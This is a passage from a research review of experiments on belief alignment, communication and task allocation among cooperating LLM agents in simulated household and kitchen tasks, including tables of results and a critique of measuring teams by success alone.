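The smallest model behaved differently. Merging lowered its success by 6.6 points when it couldn't see its partner's activity and raised it by 3.5 when it could. These effects differ by about 10 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the difference is probably real. It fits the researchers' view that new entries confuse the model when it can't see what its partner is doing with the objects. They didn't test this directly, for instance by labelling each entry with the agent that supplied it.

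The harm from prediction varied between models and conditions. These are the changes in success, in percentage points:

| Model | Neither | Merged records | Visible activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | +1.9 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −4.4 | −4.1 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −7.1 | −6.6 | −5.2 | −2.4 |

The one increase came in the smallest model's worst condition and is within the noise. The researchers think the agents committed too early. If A predicts that B will fetch the kettle, A may leave it, and if B then does something else, the kettle stays on the floor. In 11 of the 16 pairings, the agents also made fewer unnecessary rearrangements, which fits the idea that they held back for each other. But prediction also lengthened the prompt, and the model had to fit its reasoning about both agents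 into the same 250 tokens, so some of the harm may have come from the format.

A further test gave both agents a complete, accurate record of every object from the start. This shortened runs by 43% with the two Llama models. The larger model succeeded in 76.9% of tasks, compared with 77.5% in its best condition with hidden objects, and about 86% of its unnecessary rearrangements remained. Two agents can therefore agree about where everything is and still interfere with each other's work.

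These results are good evidence that pooling object records does little for success on these tasks, at least with this much time. They are weaker evidence about agreement as such, because merging also makes each record more complete and more accurate. A may save steps because it knows where the kettle is, whether or not B knows too. Separating the two would take conditions like these:

| What the software adds to the records | Accuracy | Agreement |
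|---|---|---|
| nothing | unchanged | unchanged |
| five true facts for A and five different ones for B | higher | little changed or lower |
| the same five true facts for both | higher | higher |
| the same five false facts for both | lower | higher |

If the second and third rows gave the same result, agreement would have added nothing to the value of the information. Szlatincsán and colleagues also didn't report how similar the records were before and after merging, so we don't know how much merging changed alignment.

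MECoBench includes a rougher comparison, in which a shared block of memory replaces messages. With the Qwen3-VL models that Liu and colleagues tested, shared memory consistently improved success when agents could work independently and reduced it when they had to hand objects over. Success could have dropped in the handover tasks because the agents could no longer use messages to arrange the handover.

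### Agents that keep track of beliefs

Another approach is to build agents that reason explicitly about what each of them believes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, call their system CoBel-World. Its agents write beliefs in a simple formal language. If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice records

Alice BELIEVE (Bob BELIEVE (apple IN bedroom))

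The agents first write rules together for which kinds of belief matter to the task. Each agent then updates its beliefs from what it sees and hears, predicts what its partner will do, and checks for problems, such as one agent knowing a fact the other doesn't or both planning to search the same room. It sends a message only if it finds a problem.

The researchers tested CoBel-World on two sets of simulated household and transport tasks, with three language models. It cut message text by 64–79% compared with the best competing system. It also improved efficiency over that system, by 4% when measured by objects delivered within a time limit and by 28% when measured by steps needed to finish. One competitor was CoELA, the system Zhang, Du and colleagues used in 2023 when they found that messages made little difference.

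This shows that agents can work faster while saying less, but the design doesn't isolate belief alignment. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents' beliefs matched or were true. The part of CoBel-World that updates beliefs also predicts the partner's plans and decides when to speak, so any of these could explain the gain. Removing the whole part raised the average number of steps from 52 to 68. CoELA, which has no explicit beliefs, needed only about 61 steps with the same model and tasks, so the removal evidently did more than take away alignment.

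Two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects, a CoELA agent paired with a CoBel-World agent delivered 73%, and two CoBel-World agents delivered 80%. More than half of the improvement came from replacing the first CoELA agent, even though the remaining one had no CoBel-World beliefs to align with. That could mean that one careful partner is enough to keep a team coordinated, or that CoBel-World agents are better planners.

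CoBel-World agents predict their partners' plans, although making such predictions harmed the agents that Szlatincsán and colleagues studied. The difference may have arisen because a CoBel-World agent can send a message when it predicts a conflict, while the other agents had to act on a guess. CoBel-World agents' predictions can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which Alice told Bob that she would keep exploring the office and take objects to the bed, and Bob inferred that Alice believed the bed was in the office.

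### When a promise describes the house

Suppose B tells A, "I'll make the tea." The message assigns a task, but B can hardly make tea without a kettle, so A can also infer that B's half has one. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built agents that make this kind of inference in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each agent sees its own part of the kitchen and a shared counter, and new orders arrive as the agents work. When an agent is unsure enough about who is doing what, it sends a message containing only its view of the division of labour.

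Let *p* be a statement about the hidden part of the kitchen, *b*(*p*) the listener's previous belief in it, *e* what the listener has just observed, *z* the message and *ta* a possible task allocation. The listener's new belief is proportional to

*P*(*p* | *e*) × Σ *P*(*z* | *ta*) *P*(*p* | *ta*) / *b*(*p*)

where the sum runs over the possible allocations. Suppose A gives a 50% chance that B's half contains a kettle and has observed nothing new, so that *P*(*p* | *e*) equals *b*(*p*) and the two cancel. Either B is making the tea or A is, and B's message is nine times as likely in the first case. If B is making it, there must be a kettle in B's half. If A is, the chance stays at 50%. The weight for a kettle is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the weight against is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A's belief rises from 50% to 95%, although B never mentioned a kettle.

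Dividing the task and sharing a world model therefore overlap. BC would miss this transfer because the message doesn't name the object. However, the inference depends on its assumptions. Groholski and colleagues' agents know every recipe and assume that every order can be completed. A robot that promises tea in the hope of finding a kettle would give its partner a false belief.

When both agents could see the whole kitchen, agents that exchanged messages did about as well as silent ones. When each saw only part of it, they finished 18 time steps sooner on average than the same agents did without messages, with an average speedup of 0.585 (the silent team's time divided by the talking team's, minus 1). This advantage generally grew with the number of orders. The samples are small, with six runs per combination of kitchen and number of orders. Sending messages also carried no penalty, and the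 messages always arrived.

The silent version is a good control for communication as a whole, but it removes both what messages reveal about objects and what they reveal about who is doing what. Either could explain why messages helped only when half the kitchen was hidden, because hiding it conceals the partner's actions as well as objects. Letting messages update an agent's beliefs about the allocation of tasks but not about objects would separate the two effects. Groholski and colleagues didn't report such a test.

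### The case for judging by success alone

With so many ways to misread a measure of alignment, one might give up on it and judge teams only by results. The argument goes like this:

1. The owner of the house wants it tidy and doesn't care what the robots believe.
2. A difference in beliefs that could never affect any outcome doesn't matter.
3. If a difference could affect an outcome, researchers can add a task in which it does, such as one where B's battery dies halfway through.
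4. So a sufficiently varied set of tasks makes measures of belief unnecessary.

Belief measures can also reward the wrong thing, such as repeated searches, and training robots to raise BC might teach them to recite inventories.

Researchers can design tasks in which success shows that information passed between agents. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and storage that each agent's prompt described as its own. Two of the agents could not finish without each other's results, so dividing the work couldn't help. In one run, one agent could work out the digit sum of 861298 (34) and the other that of 659838 (39), and the answer to both problems was the product, 1,326. When the storage was secretly shared, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 with software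 that another researcher had built independently. With private storage and otherwise identical instructions, they never did.

The argument's weak point is its third premise, because researchers can't list every situation in advance, and some failures are too rare for a success rate to reveal. In MECoBench, agents spread a false belief that the task was complete in 1% to 1.5% of cases. When this happened in tasks where agents could work independently, success fell by 73.7%. With 96 such tasks, a researcher would expect about one case, and the overall success rate would fall by about one point, well within the noise. A researcher who asked the agents whether the task was complete and compared their answers with the simulator would catch the error the first time it happened.

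A success rate also doesn't show what to fix. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. Almost every team must then have failed, just as with private storage. But these agents could have found the missing number by checking again, while agents with private storage could not.

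There are good reasons to measure beliefs alongside results, but we still need to show that the belief measures predict outcomes. One test would be to record how much A's and B's beliefs overlap halfway through each of many runs, then switch B off. If the overlap, especially in true beliefs about B's half, doesn't predict how quickly A finds the kettle, the owner has little reason to care about it.
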